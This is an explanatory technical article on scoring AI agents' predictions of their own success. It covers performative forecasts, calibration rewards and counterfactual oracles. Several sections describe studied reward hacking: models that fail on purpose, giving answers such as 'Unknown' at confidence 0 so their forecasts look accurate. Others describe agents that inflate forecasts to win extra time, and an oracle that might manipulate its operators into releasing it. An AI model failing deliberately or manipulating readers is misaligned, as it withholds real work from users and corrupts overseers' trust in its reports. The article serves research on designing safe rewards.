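# Scoring an agent's predictions of its own success only where the prediction cannot affect the result

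## Self-forecasts and how they can change the result they predict

An AI agent is a language model that works through a task in many steps on its own. It reads an instruction, runs a command or clicks on a page, reads the output, and picks the next step. A self-forecast is an agent's stated probability that its own attempt at a task will succeed. Someone who knows that a coding agent has a one-in-five chance of fixing a bug can give the bug to an engineer, allow the agent more time, or skip the attempt. Developers can also train agents to make better forecasts by rewarding those that turn out close to the result.

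An agent's forecast of its own success can change the result, unlike a weather forecast, which has no effect on the weather. An agent that says it will probably fail may get help or lose its remaining time, and either response alters the result. One family of training designs deals with this by grading the forecast only in attempts that it could not have affected.

### The setting

An episode is one attempt at one task, from the instruction to the graded result. At the end, an automatic check, such as a suite of software tests, grades the attempt as a success (1) or a failure (0). The success probability, p, is the chance that the attempt passes the check, given how the agent acts. The acting process chooses the agent's steps. It consists of the model's working tokens (the pieces of text in which it reasons and writes commands), its tool calls, and any program or person directing them.

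Training here means reinforcement learning. The agent makes many attempts, and each attempt receives a numerical reward. An algorithm then adjusts the model so that the text and actions that preceded high rewards become more likely. The credit of a token or action is the part of the reward that the algorithm assigns to it.

Hathidara (2026) built a small version of this in *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?* A 7-billion-parameter model did household chores in ALFWorld, a text-only simulator. At every step it wrote an action and, on the next line, a whole number from 0 to 100 giving its confidence that the attempt would succeed. Hathidara ran six attempts at each task and graded every number against the final result of its attempt.

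Developers can also ask for the forecast at other times. Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, asked for probabilities before any coding began, at a quarter, half and three quarters of the way through, and after the agent had produced its patch (a proposed change to the code). A forecast made at the start can influence the whole attempt, but one made after the last step can matter only if somebody reopens the work or if training on the forecast's score affects later attempts.

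### Grading a probability

An agent is calibrated when its stated probabilities match observed frequencies, so that about 70% of the tasks it forecasts at 70% succeed. Agents mostly overestimate their chances. On 100 coding tasks, Kaddour and colleagues found that GPT-5.2-Codex gave finished patches an average 73% chance of passing when 35% passed, and Gemini 3 Pro gave 77% when 22% passed. The estimates came from a separate copy of the model that could read the code but not change it, so the gap was forecasting error and not an effect of the estimates on the results. In *Blind Spots* (2026), models estimated their chances on command-line tasks from the description alone. They overestimated by amounts ranging from 13 percentage points for the best-calibrated model on the easier of two benchmarks to 41 points for the worst on the harder one.

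An agent can be well calibrated without being able to tell which tasks it is likely to fail. For example, an agent that succeeds on a third of its tasks and always forecasts 33% is perfectly calibrated. Hathidara reports a similar effect. Training lowered the agent's average stated confidence from 0.475 to between 0.08 and 0.16, against a success rate of 0.057 counted step by step, and Hathidara attributes much of the improvement in calibration to the agent learning how rarely it succeeds. Confidence scores can also be useful despite poor calibration. *Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents* (2026) reports scores that were too high to serve as probabilities but still helped to rank likelier successes above likelier failures.

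Trainers therefore want a grade that reflects both the level of the forecast and how well it distinguishes between cases. A proper scoring rule is a formula for grading probabilities whose expected score is best when the forecaster reports its true belief, provided the report does not affect the outcome. The most common such rule, the Brier score, is the squared difference between the forecast and the result. Lower is better, so trainers subtract it when they use it as a reward. Hathidara's reward for a confidence c and a result Y was 1 − (c − Y)².

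Suppose an attempt has a 70% chance of success. If the agent reports 0.7, a success costs (0.7 − 1)² = 0.09 and a failure costs 0.7² = 0.49, so the expected loss is 0.7 × 0.09 + 0.3 × 0.49 = 0.21. A boast of 0.9 has an expected loss of 0.7 × 0.01 + 0.3 × 0.81 = 0.25. Modesty at 0.5 also comes to 0.25. For any report f, the expected loss is

p(1 − p) + (f − p)².

The quantity p(1 − p) measures how unpredictable the result is. It is largest when p = 1/2 and zero when the result is certain. The quantity (f − p)² is the forecaster's error. If the forecast cannot affect p, the forecaster can reduce only the error, and an honest forecast reduces it to zero. A forecast that changes p also changes p(1 − p), so honesty is no longer guaranteed to give the best expected score.

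### Three routes from the forecast to the result

The process that chooses an agent's actions may read the agent's forecast. A language model normally writes its forecast into the same running text from which it picks its next step, so it can read the number unless a developer removes it. In *Agentic Uncertainty Quantification*, Zhang, Choubey and colleagues (2026) deliberately made the forecast available. Their agent stored its stated confidence at each step in memory, with a written explanation of its doubts, and chose later steps with access to both. Success on ALFWorld rose from 63.6% to 65.7%. The gain is small, and the experiment does not isolate the effect of the number because the memory also held the explanation. Success reached 74.3% when a program also forced the agent to rethink every step whose confidence fell below a threshold.

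A forecast can also change the result when a person or a piece of software acts on it. Kaddour and colleagues propose stopping runs early when they are likely to fail, calling in a human, and sending doubtful patches to reviewers. *Blind Spots* also suggests adjusting the number of turns and the amount of thinking an agent may use. *LEASH* (Wang, Oh and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that passes computer tasks from a cheap model to a stronger one when trouble looks likely. The trigger is a pattern in the cheap model's internal activations, not a stated probability, but a self-forecast could be used the same way. Switching on the hand-offs raised success on the OSWorld benchmark from 41.15% to 67.94%. Much of the gain came simply from using the stronger model, since handing over a similar share of tasks at random reached 61.72%. The source of the gain hardly matters for grading the prediction,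 because whenever the stronger model solves a task that the cheap model would have failed, a correct warning of failure looks wrong.

Cancelling a run has the opposite effect, because a stopped run cannot succeed and the prediction of failure comes true whether or not it was right. *BAGEN* (2026) tests whether agents can recognise early that a task is impossible within the remaining budget, so that someone can stop the run and save the money. Once the run is stopped, nobody finds out what it would have done. Acting on such warnings can also reduce the number of tasks solved. In *Disentangling Task Difficulty from Run-Level Failure in Agent Failure Prediction* (2026), a policy whose only response to predicted failure was to abort the run solved between 17.2 and 49.0 fewer tasks than a policy that shifted its budget between tasks. The comparison does not show how many of the aborted runs would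 have recovered.

The remaining way a forecast can change the result is through training, even if nobody reads the forecast. If part of the reward depends on the forecast's accuracy, and the algorithm credits that part to the agent's actions, training makes the agent more likely to act in ways that bring the result into line with the forecast. Failure is usually easier to bring about than success. *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration* (Tan, Lin and Motani, 2026) uses the term "confidence reward hacking" for the question-answering version, in which a model answers wrongly so that its confidence looks accurate. Hathidara's training made this kind of effect possible by crediting each step with both the result and the forecast's score, but task success stayed between 18.9% and 20.3%, compared with 20.1% before training. This is mildly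 reassuring, but it comes from one small model on one simulator, in training that also rewarded success directly.

### Self-fulfilling and self-defeating forecasts

As *Performative Prediction* (2023) recounts, Oskar Morgenstern held that an economic forecast published with enough authority changes the economy it describes and so invalidates itself. In 1954 Grunberg and Modigliani, writing on prices, and Simon, writing on elections, replied that one can in principle find a forecast that equals the outcome it causes. Such a forecast, called a fixed point, is still correct after people have read it and acted on it.

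A forecast can be self-fulfilling or self-defeating. Chan (2022), in *Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction*, uses inflation as an example of the first, because people who expect prices to rise buy early and push prices up. The example of the second is an election in which a forecast that the favourite is almost certain to win keeps the favourite's supporters at home. An agent's forecast that it will fail a task fulfils itself if it leads someone to cancel the task, and defeats itself if it leads them to bring in a stronger model that succeeds.

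Sometimes no fixed point exists. *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (2025) gives a stylised pandemic example in which a forecast above one half that infections will be high triggers social distancing, which keeps infections low, while any lower forecast triggers nothing and infections soar, so every published forecast is wrong. The same can happen with an agent's self-forecast. Suppose a program hands the task to a stronger model, which succeeds 90% of the time, whenever the self-forecast is below 0.5, and otherwise leaves it to the agent, which succeeds 30% of the time. No forecast then matches the chance of success it leads to. The forecast with the lowest expected Brier loss is exactly 0.5, which leaves the task with the agent, so training on that score would teach the agent to turn down help.

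*Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (2025) shows that calibrated forecasts are always achievable, even when they shape their own outcomes, but warns that they are not always desirable. For example, if a program cancels every run given a zero chance of success, forecasting zero for every task is a fixed point where every forecast is correct but no work gets done.

### A running example

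In a hypothetical example, an attempt succeeds with probability 0.5 if nobody sees the agent's forecast. If a manager sees the forecast, f, and gives promising attempts more time and unpromising ones less, the probability becomes 0.3 + 0.5f. The chance of success then ranges from 30% when the manager sees a forecast of 0 to 80% when the manager sees a forecast of 1.

The agent could report the fixed point, the forecast that is still accurate after the manager acts on it. Solving f = 0.3 + 0.5f gives f = 0.6.

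An agent that maximises its score will instead report 1. If it reports f, it succeeds with probability 0.3 + 0.5f, for a Brier loss of (1 − f)², and fails with probability 0.7 − 0.5f, for a loss of f². The expected loss simplifies to 0.3 − 0.1f, which is lowest at f = 1.

| Shown forecast f | True chance of success | Error, (f − p)² | Unpredictability, p(1 − p) | Expected Brier loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
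| 0 | 0.30 | 0.09 | 0.21 | 0.30 |
| 0.5 | 0.55 | 0.0025 | 0.2475 | 0.25 |
| 0.6 | 0.60 | 0 | 0.24 | 0.24 |
| 1 | 0.80 | 0.04 | 0.16 | 0.20 |

When the agent reports 1, it claims certainty about an attempt that fails one time in five, yet the report still improves its score. Moving from 0.6 to 1 adds 0.04 of error but removes 0.08 of unpredictability, because the manager's extra time has made success closer to certain.

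The direction of the error depends on where the fixed point lies. If the shown chance were 0.2 + 0.5f, with a fixed point of 0.4, the expected loss would be 0.2 + 0.1f and the best report would be 0. Reporting 0 would lower the agent's success rate to 20%. Chan derives the same pattern for the Brier score in a model of this form, where forecasts are too high when the fixed point is above one half and too low when it is below. *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules* (Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues, 2023) shows that under any strictly proper rule the best-scoring report is generally not a fixed point. However, the best report is at an extreme here largely because the assumed influence is strong. With the earlier fixed point of 0.6 but a slope of 0.2 instead of 0.5, the best report is about 0.63 and the true chance about 0.61, an error that few users would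 notice.

Now suppose that nobody sees the forecast. The success probability is 0.5 whatever the agent reports, so the expected loss from reporting f is 0.25 + (f − 0.5)², and the best report is 0.5. Of the three answers, 0.5, 0.6 and 1, only 0.5 is the agent's chance of success without the forecast's influence, and only scoring without that influence makes it the best report. It is correct only for that case. If the manager later reads 0.5 and acts on it, the true chance becomes 0.55.

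Developers can score a forecast without letting it affect the result in two ways. They can use a hidden forecast, which the acting process never sees. Or they can use the forecast in most episodes but, with a small probability ε called the withholding rate, randomly withhold it from everyone who could act on it, and grade only the withheld forecasts. Random withholding comes from proposals for a counterfactual oracle, a question-answering system that earns reward only when nobody reads its answer. Both methods stop the acting process and the manager from responding to a forecast that is scored, but neither on its own stops training from crediting the agent's actions with the forecast's score. An agent can therefore still learn to predict failure and then fail, even if nobody reads the prediction.

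## Why paying for accurate self-forecasts can pay for deliberate failure

If an agent's chance of success is p, an honest forecast has an expected Brier loss of p(1 − p). The agent can bring that loss to zero by forecasting certain failure and then doing nothing or handing in nonsense. This is the confidence reward hacking that Tan and colleagues describe. They include abstentions whenever the grader marks them as wrong.

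Whether deliberate failure is worthwhile depends on what the agent gives up by failing, which depends on how much the trainer rewards success.

### The arithmetic of giving up

Suppose the trainer pays w for a success and subtracts λ times the Brier score. An agent that tries its best and forecasts honestly then expects

wp − λp(1 − p).

Suppose a trainer rewards only the forecast (w = 0 and λ = 1). An agent with a 60% chance of success that tries its best and reports 0.6 has an expected score of −0.6 × 0.4 = −0.24. If it fails deliberately and reports 0, it scores 0, the highest score available, which it could expect to match by trying only if it were certain to succeed.

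If the trainer sets both weights to 1, the formula becomes p − p(1 − p) = p². The same agent now expects 0.36 from trying and 0 from giving up, and improving its chances always raises its expected reward. This is true for any λ up to w, because the slope of the expected reward, w − λ + 2λp, is then positive for every p above zero.

With w = 1 and λ = 2, an agent that tries and forecasts honestly has an expected reward of 2p² − p, which is negative whenever p is below 0.5. At a 30% chance of success, the expected reward is −0.12, so the agent does better by forecasting failure and then failing deliberately, which gives a reward of zero. When λ is larger than w, deliberate failure gives the higher expected reward whenever p is below 1 − w/λ. If a trainer keeps w = 1 but sets λ = 4 to get especially good forecasts, the agent does better by failing every task where its chance of success is below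 75%.

Getting better at a task can also lower the reward. With λ = 2, when an agent's chance of success improves from 10% to 15%, its expected reward drops from −0.08 to −0.105 because its results have become harder to predict. The reward keeps falling until p = 0.25. Between 0.25 and 0.5, improvement raises the reward, but giving up still yields a higher one. Training can gradually produce an agent that always gives up, by increasing the share of attempts in which it does so.

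The logarithmic score, or log score, is another common proper scoring rule. It is the natural logarithm of the probability that the forecaster gave to what actually happened. A forecast of 0.9 scores ln 0.9 = −0.11 after a success and ln 0.1 = −2.30 after a failure. With a payment of 1 for success and a weight of 1 on the log score, an honest agent expects

p + p ln p + (1 − p) ln(1 − p),

which is negative below p ≈ 0.648. Even an agent that succeeds on 60% of attempts would do better to fail all of them.

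The table gives the expected reward of an agent that tries its best and forecasts honestly. An agent that gives up and forecasts failure earns 0 in every row, so wherever an entry is negative, giving up earns more than trying.

| Reward | p = 0.1 | p = 0.25 | p = 0.5 | p = 0.6 | p = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Success only (w = 1, λ = 0) | 0.10 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.60 | 0.90 |
| Success and a third of the Brier score (w = 1, λ = 1/3) | 0.07 | 0.19 | 0.42 | 0.52 | 0.87 |
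| Success and Brier score, equal weights (w = λ = 1) | 0.01 | 0.06 | 0.25 | 0.36 | 0.81 |
| Success and double Brier score (w = 1, λ = 2) | −0.08 | −0.13 | 0.00 | 0.12 | 0.72 |
| Success and log score, equal weights | −0.23 | −0.31 | −0.19 | −0.07 | 0.57 |
| Brier score only (w = 0, λ = 1) | −0.09 | −0.19 | −0.25 | −0.24 | −0.09 |

### Rewards under which trying always pays

In *Beyond Binary Rewards*, Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025) trained language models with the equal weighting, w = λ = 1, and called the method reinforcement learning with calibration rewards (RLCR). They proved that, for any given answer, the expected reward is highest when the model's stated confidence equals the chance that the answer is right. They also proved that if the model reports its confidence this way, the answer most likely to be right has the highest expected reward.

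The first result holds because the reward for success does not depend on the forecast, so adding it to a proper scoring rule does not change the best report. For the second, Damani and colleagues compared the penalties for success and failure after the same forecast f. The Brier penalty is (1 − f)² for a success and f² for a failure, which makes the penalty for success larger by 1 − 2f. This difference is never greater than 1, so a reward of 1 for success always offsets it. Under the log score, the difference is ln((1 − f)/f), which grows without limit as f approaches zero, so no fixed reward offsets it for every f.

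The same comparison shows why the result does not depend on good calibration. Suppose λ = 2 and an agent has forecast a 0.1 chance of success. If it fails, it loses 2 × 0.01 = 0.02. If it succeeds, it gains 1 but loses 2 × 0.81 = 1.62, for a total of −0.62, so it scores higher by failing. When λ ≤ w, a success earns at least as much as a failure after every possible forecast, so even an agent that forecasts badly has no reason to fail.

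Tan and colleagues worked out the full set of rewards with this property, including those where the payment for success varies with the forecast. Write A(f) for the reward after a success and B(f) for the reward after a failure. They call a reward scheme non-hackable if it meets three requirements:

- A confident success earns more than a hesitant one, and a confident failure earns less than a hesitant one.
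- The honest forecast gives the highest expected reward.
- The expected reward of an honest agent rises with its chance of success.

The strict version requires each of these conditions to hold without ties. The weak version allows ties, so rewarding success alone counts as weakly non-hackable. That reward gives the agent no reason to fail, but also no reason to state its confidence accurately.

By their theorem, a scheme meets the weak version exactly when A is at least as large as B as the forecast approaches zero and, for some nonnegative function v(f), A rises at the rate (1 − f)v(f) and B falls at the rate f·v(f). If v is positive everywhere, the scheme is strictly non-hackable. The condition at zero rules out deliberate failure because A never falls and B never rises as the forecast increases. For the Brier reward, v is 2λ, A starts at w − λ and B starts at 0, so the condition is again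 λ ≤ w.

They also explain how an agent would exploit a scheme that fails the test. If a 10% chance of success earns more than a 20% chance, an agent capable of 20% can try properly in half its attempts, write gibberish in the rest and report 0.1 every time. With λ = 2, that raises its expected reward from −0.12 to −0.08. An agent that knows which attempts it is deliberately failing can report 0 for those and 0.2 for the others, which raises its expected reward to −0.06.

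The safe schemes can also be understood as a quiz. In a framework by Kalai and colleagues that Tan and colleagues build on, a right answer earns 1, a wrong answer loses t/(1 − t) and declining to answer earns 0, so answering has a positive expected score only if the chance of being right is above the threshold t. Suppose the agent states its forecast before it learns the threshold, and answers only if the forecast is higher. Averaging its score over many thresholds gives a weakly non-hackable reward, whatever distribution of thresholds the trainer uses. If lower thresholds are more common, in proportion to 1 − t, the average is exactly the RLCR reward. An honest agent never answers when it expects to lose, so its expected score is never below the 0 it would get by giving up.

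### What happened in training

Damani and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B, a 7-billion-parameter model, on 20,000 questions adapted from HotpotQA, a dataset whose questions require facts from two paragraphs. They removed one or both of the necessary paragraphs from two-thirds of the questions so that the model would often have good reason to be unsure. The model wrote its reasoning, an answer, an analysis of what might be wrong with the answer, and its confidence.

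On HotpotQA questions with both paragraphs present, the RLCR model answered 62.1% correctly, against 63.0% for a model trained on success alone. Its expected calibration error, the average gap between stated confidence and accuracy after sorting answers into ten groups by confidence, was 0.03 against 0.37. RLCR was also slightly better calibrated than a separate model trained only to judge another model's answers, which had an error of 0.07. Training on mathematics gave a similar result, with accuracy of 72.7% against 72.9% and a calibration error of 0.10 against 0.26. The improvement carried over less well to six datasets unlike the HotpotQA training questions, where the error was 0.21 against 0.46.

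They also took a model already trained to do the task well and applied only the Brier reward for its forecast to everything it wrote. Accuracy fell to zero because the model gave empty or trivial answers with a confidence of 0, which earned a perfect Brier score.

One experiment tested the log score with a small guessing game. The model saw up to five draws from an unknown distribution over five options and had to predict the next draw, or answer −1 with a confidence of 0 if it was very unsure. A model trained on success plus the log score answered −1 almost every time and got nothing right. A model trained with the Brier score instead kept guessing and was right 34.4% of the time. On HotpotQA, however, the model trained with the log score reached 59.5% accuracy and showed no sign of deliberate failure. Both tasks contain the incentive, so the incentive alone does not determine whether a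 model will learn to exploit it.

Tan and colleagues looked for the behaviour by training Qwen 2.5 3B Instruct, a 3-billion-parameter model, on four ordinary datasets: HotpotQA, a harder version of HotpotQA with two source passages removed at random, and two maths datasets, BigMath and DeepMath-103K. They repeated part of the work with Qwen 3 4B and Gemma 4 E2B, and the results mostly agreed. The table shows the 3-billion-parameter model's accuracy after training.

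| Reward | BigMath, hard | DeepMath, hard | HotpotQA-Modified, easy | HotpotQA-Modified, hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Success only | 32.3% | 41.9% | 62.7% | 21.0% |
| Success and Brier score, equal weights | 31.2% | 39.8% | 63.2% | 20.3% |
| Success and double Brier score | 31.9% | 0.0% | 53.0% | 9.6% |
| Success and log score, equal weights | 27.5% | 0.0% | 20.2% | 2.0% |
| Success and log score, weight 0.19 | 31.4% | 42.6% | 62.7% | 20.9% |
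| Brier score only | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

Rewarding only the forecast again destroyed accuracy everywhere, with both the Brier score and the log score. Accuracy also fell when the reward included success but gave it too little weight. On HotpotQA-Modified, doubling the weight on the Brier score removed 16% of the correct answers to easy questions and 54% of those to hard ones. Using the log score instead removed 68% and 90%. These results fit the arithmetic, since failure most often earns more reward when the chance of success is low, and the log score has the higher threshold. By the end of training, the model was giving answers such as "Unknown" with a confidence of 0.

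The same two rewards eliminated accuracy on DeepMath, even on the easy problems, but the double Brier weight lowered accuracy on hard BigMath problems by less than half a percentage point. The threshold alone cannot explain this, because the model solved only about a third of those problems when trained on success alone. The easy BigMath problems may have kept the model from giving up on the hard ones. It solved 95% of the easy ones, so real attempts kept earning high rewards, and it may not have been able to tell the groups apart well enough to give up on only one. This effect would have been weaker on DeepMath, where accuracy was 53% on the easiest group. The model may also have given up on some BigMath problems that it would have got wrong anyway, which would not show in its accuracy. Tan and colleagues leave when the behaviour appears to future work.

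A trainer could easily miss this kind of selective failure. Overall accuracy can rise throughout training if the agent improves on easy questions while giving up on hard ones. Calibration measures don't reveal the problem either, because an agent that predicts it will fail and then fails on purpose is perfectly calibrated.

With a weight of 0.19 (1/ln 202), the log score was safe at every forecast the model could make, though no weight makes it safe at every possible forecast. At that weight, a success earns less than a failure only after forecasts below 1/203, and the lowest of the 101 confidence values the model could choose was 1/202. A developer can get the same protection by clipping, which means treating every forecast below some small number as equal to that number.

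These experiments used models with at most 7 billion parameters, and each question had one short answer that was either right or wrong. An agent working for hours on a software project has many more ways to fail, including ones that look like honest effort. But in a long task, it may be harder for training to connect an early decision with a forecasting score at the end. Neither group tested which effect is stronger.

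### Why the equal weighting may be too close to the limit

Xuan, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *The Confidence Dichotomy*, tested the rewards on models closer to agents, which answered questions by searching a copy of Wikipedia over several turns. They trained three models of 3 to 7 billion parameters and tested each on three sets of questions. With the equal weighting, accuracy was lower than with ordinary training for success in eight of the nine comparisons. The worst case was Qwen2.5-3B on questions that people had typed into Google, where accuracy fell from 43.1% to 22.3%. Meanwhile, the forecasts ranked a success above a failure 94% of the time, up from 60%, and their calibration error fell from 0.528 to 0.091.

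Xuan and colleagues interpret the lost accuracy as reward hacking. This is compatible with the theorem that equal weighting gives no incentive to fail, because the theorem is about which behaviour gets the most reward, and training does not always find that behaviour. They point out that with w = λ = 1, the lowest reward for a success equals the highest reward for a failure. Both rewards are 0, and both occur when the forecast is 0. A model that has learned to forecast 0 on some kind of question therefore gets no extra reward for answering it correctly, so training does not push it to improve its answers until its forecasts rise again.

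Even with honest forecasts, the equal weighting gives very little reward for trying hard tasks. An agent with a 5% chance of success has an expected reward of 0.05 when the trainer rewards only success, but p² = 0.0025 under the equal weighting. Suppose the trainer subtracts 0.01 for the time and computation that a real attempt uses. Under the equal weighting, the agent then gets a higher expected reward by giving up on every task where its chance of success is below 10%. That threshold would be 1% if the trainer rewarded only success, and about 1.5% with λ = 1/3.

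Xuan and colleagues tried two ways of widening the gap between the rewards for success and failure. One reduced λ to 1/3, so that even a success with a forecast of 0 gets 2/3. In all nine comparisons, accuracy then stayed within about 2 percentage points of ordinary training or exceeded it. The other used a new reward that gives 1 + β₁(1 − (1 − f)²) for a success and −β₂f² for a failure, so every success gets at least 1 and no failure gets more than 0. Accuracy never fell by more than 0.7 points, and it rose in six of the nine comparisons.

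If β₁ = β₂ = β, the second reward is the familiar Brier reward with λ = β and w = 1 + β, which always satisfies λ < w. If β₁ and β₂ differ, reporting honestly no longer maximizes the agent's expected reward. For example, if β₁ is twice β₂, an agent with a 50% chance of success does best to report 67%.

Some of the results from Tan and colleagues also suggest that meeting the condition is not enough. One of their strictly non-hackable schemes gives a reward of f for a success and f + ln(1 − f) for a failure. An honest agent with a low chance of success gets about half as much reward from it as from the equal Brier weighting. On easy DeepMath problems, the model trained with this scheme reached 33.1%, compared with 53.1% when only success was rewarded and 51.1% with the equal Brier weighting. The scheme gives the model no reason to fail but also little reason to attempt hard problems, which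 may explain the lower result. Nobody has tested this explanation directly. In the same experiments the equal Brier weighting did little harm, so the search results may partly depend on the particular agents or training method.

A developer who wants a margin of safety can still set λ well below w, but this weakens the agent's incentive to forecast well, because the penalty for misjudging its chances is λ(f − p)². In the search experiments, the 3-billion-parameter model had a calibration error of 0.307 with λ = 1/3, compared with 0.528 under ordinary training and 0.091 under equal weighting. This comparison makes equal weighting look better than it is, because a model that gives up on a question can easily predict the result.

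Safe schemes also differ in how much they penalise forecasts that are too high relative to forecasts that are too low. The Brier score penalises a forecast that is 0.2 too high as much as one that is 0.2 too low. Tan and colleagues designed some schemes that penalise forecasts less for being too high and others that penalise them less for being too low. Models trained with the first kind tended to be more overconfident than models trained with the second. A developer who prefers false alarms to missed failures could therefore choose the second kind.

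### Forecasts that someone reads

With safe weights, the trainer can grade the forecast in every episode and use all of the data, and the agent has no reason to fail for the sake of its forecasting score. This solves the problem of deliberate failure if nobody acts on the forecast, the forecast does not influence the agent's own steps, and training actually finds the behaviour that the reward favours.

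The proofs assume, however, that the forecast does not change the chance of success. In the earlier example of a manager who gives more time to promising attempts, a forecast of f led to a success probability of 0.3 + 0.5f and an expected Brier loss of 0.3 − 0.1f. Under the equal weighting, the agent's expected reward is the success probability minus the Brier loss, or 0.6f. The best report is still 1, although the true chance is then only 0.8. The incentive to exaggerate is six times as strong as with the Brier loss alone, because a higher forecast both improves the forecasting score and leads to more successes by getting the agent extra time.

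In the less favourable version of the example, where the chance of success was 0.2 + 0.5f, the best report under the forecasting score alone was 0. Adding the reward for success changes the expected total reward to 0.4f, which makes 1 the best report. The agent no longer reports a low chance to make its failure predictable, but it now claims to be certain of success when its true chance is 0.7. In both versions, the best report is the same false 1 whenever λ is no larger than w.

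## The counterfactual oracle's scoring rule, applied to an agent's own success

A trainer can remove the incentive to report a false 1 by scoring the forecast only when nobody has read it. Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017), in *Safe Uses of AI Oracles*, developed this idea for an oracle, an AI system that can only answer questions. They worried that a very capable oracle would choose its answers for their effect on readers, and might even persuade its operators to release it. They assumed that at least one possible answer would free the oracle, and that being free would give it the highest possible reward.

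An operator could prevent this by always switching the oracle off before anyone sees its answer, but that would remove the oracle's incentive to be accurate along with its incentive to manipulate.

### The design step by step

The counterfactual oracle gets around this by grading a few answers that nobody reads:

1. A user asks about a quantity F that a machine can measure later, such as a share price in three months. The oracle produces an answer, o.
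2. With a small probability, an erasure event E hides the answer.
3. If E happens, no person ever sees the answer. An automatic system stores it, waits for the true value of F, and rewards the oracle according to how close the answer came.
4. If E does not happen, the oracle receives a reward of zero and shuts down. Only then do people read the answer.

In the last step, the oracle's reward is fixed at zero before anyone can act on the answer, so the readers' actions cannot raise it.

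The reward is

R = I_E · S(F, o),

where I_E is 1 if the erasure happens and 0 if it does not, and S is a proper scoring rule. F can be any number here, not only a success or a failure, and the expected score is highest when o equals the expected value of F.

If erasure has probability ε, the expected reward for an answer is ε times its expected score in erased episodes. The factor ε shrinks the reward for every answer equally, so it does not change which answer is best. In erased episodes nobody has read o, so it cannot affect F:

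E(F | E, o) = E(F | E).

The left side is the expected value of F given that the erasure happened and the oracle answered o, and the right side is conditioned only on the erasure. Because the two are equal, the scoring rule again rewards an honest answer, and the best answer is o = E(F | E), the expected value of F when nobody reads the answer.

In the manager example, F is the result of the attempt, and the best forecast is 0.5, the chance of success when the manager does not read the forecast. With the Brier score and ε = 0.1, this forecast scores −0.025 on average, against −0.05 for a forecast of 1. These averages do not depend on how strongly the manager reacts to the forecasts that are shown.

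Armstrong and O'Rourke give a general recipe for the scoring rule. Take any smooth curve g that bends upwards everywhere, and set

S(F, o) = g(o) + (F − o)g′(o),

where g′(o) is the slope of the curve at o. This is the height, at F, of the straight line that touches the curve at o. Such a line lies below the curve everywhere except where it touches, so the expected score is highest when the oracle picks the line that touches at the expected value of F. With g(o) = o², the score is 2oF − o², which equals −(F − o)² plus F². Armstrong and O'Rourke point out that the extra F² makes no difference, because the oracle has no influence over it.

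### What the simulation found

They tested the design on 26 fictional companies whose base profits, earned if nobody saw a prediction, ran from 25 down to 0. When the public saw the prediction, a company's profit became 0.7 times its base profit plus 0.6 times the prediction. A company with a base profit of 6 therefore made 7.8 if the oracle predicted 6. The oracle was a small neural network that predicted a company's profit from its name. It learned only from erased episodes.

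The oracle's error fell to zero in episodes where its prediction was erased, but not in those where it was read. Even after perfect training, the oracle predicts 6 for a company that then makes 7.8, and 25 for one that then makes 32.5. If every company comes up equally often, its mean squared error on read episodes should settle at about 19.

A network trained on read episodes would learn to predict 10.5 instead. If it first predicted 6, the profit would be 7.8. Training would then raise the prediction, which would raise the profit to 8.88, and so on up to the fixed point of 10.5. Both answers are correct, 6 for the profit when no prediction is published and 10.5 for the profit when that prediction is published. A reader who wants to know what will happen next may prefer 10.5. Heitzig (2026), in *Unbiased Canonical Set-Valued Oracles via Lattice Theory*, objects that the premise of an unread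 answer is false as soon as someone reads it.

The simulation shows what an ordinary learner learns from the reward. It does not test the design against a manipulative oracle, since a network that learns 26 numbers cannot plan to deceive anyone. The case for safety depends on the formula and on whether the erasure keeps everyone from seeing the answer.

### Which causal links the design cuts

In *Understanding Agent Incentives using Causal Influence Diagrams*, Everitt, Ortega and colleagues (2019) analysed the design using a causal influence diagram, which has a node for each decision, reward and other relevant fact, and arrows from causes to effects. A system has an incentive to control a fact if the power to set it would raise the best expected reward the system could get. They proved that a diagram allows such an incentive only if a chain of arrows still leads from the fact to the reward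 after one removes any information the decision does not need.

In ordinary question answering, the answer affects the world because people act on what they read, and the world affects the reward because the reward depends on whether the answer came true. The system therefore has both a means of changing the world and a reason to do so. The counterfactual oracle uses a biased coin to choose between a read mode and a reward mode, each of which removes one of these effects.

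| Setting | Can the answer change the world? | Does the reward depend on the world? |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary question answering | Yes | Yes |
| Read mode | Yes | No, the reward is always 0 |
| Reward mode | No, nobody reads the answer | Yes |

In reward mode, the oracle would still benefit if the world changed to fit its answer, but it can't cause that change because nobody reads the answer. In read mode, its answer can affect the world, but it has no reason to exploit this because it receives no reward. *Modeling AGI Safety Frameworks with Causal Influence Diagrams* (Everitt, Kumar and colleagues, 2019) diagrams the same idea as two copies of the world. People read the answer in the actual copy, and the reward comes only from the copy in which they do not.

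These conclusions hold only if the diagram includes every arrow. For example, if a second forecaster gives the manager the same information, the answer can affect the world through a path that the erasure does not cut.

### Erasure as a way of choosing training data

The design can be described as ordinary supervised learning, in which a trainer compares a model's output with a known correct answer, called a label, and adjusts the model to reduce the difference. Wei Dai (2019), in *Counterfactual Oracles = online supervised learning with random selection of training episodes*, points out that "erasure" just means the trainer has selected the episode for training. The label must come from a process that the model's output cannot influence, though the people or machines producing it may look at the question. Training also continues while people use the system, so that the model can adjust when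 the questions change.

Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, had described the random selection in Arbital's *Counterfactual oversight vs. training data*. After the model has responded to cases in real use, the trainer picks a random subset to label. A model that cannot predict which cases will be picked cannot behave well only on those. A test set collected in advance lacks this protection, because real cases may differ from it in ways the model can detect. For instance, a coding agent trained on old repositories may forecast its own success well on those but poorly on a new customer's code.

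The model must also be unable to predict the draw, because the reward is zero for every answer that people read. If it could recognise those cases, the reward would give it no incentive to answer them accurately.

Christiano's guarantee covers everything the model can see when it answers, but not what happens afterwards. The randomly chosen companies look like the others at that point, but their later profits differ because nobody has read a prediction about them. The oracle answers 6 whether or not its prediction will be read, and is right in only one of those cases.

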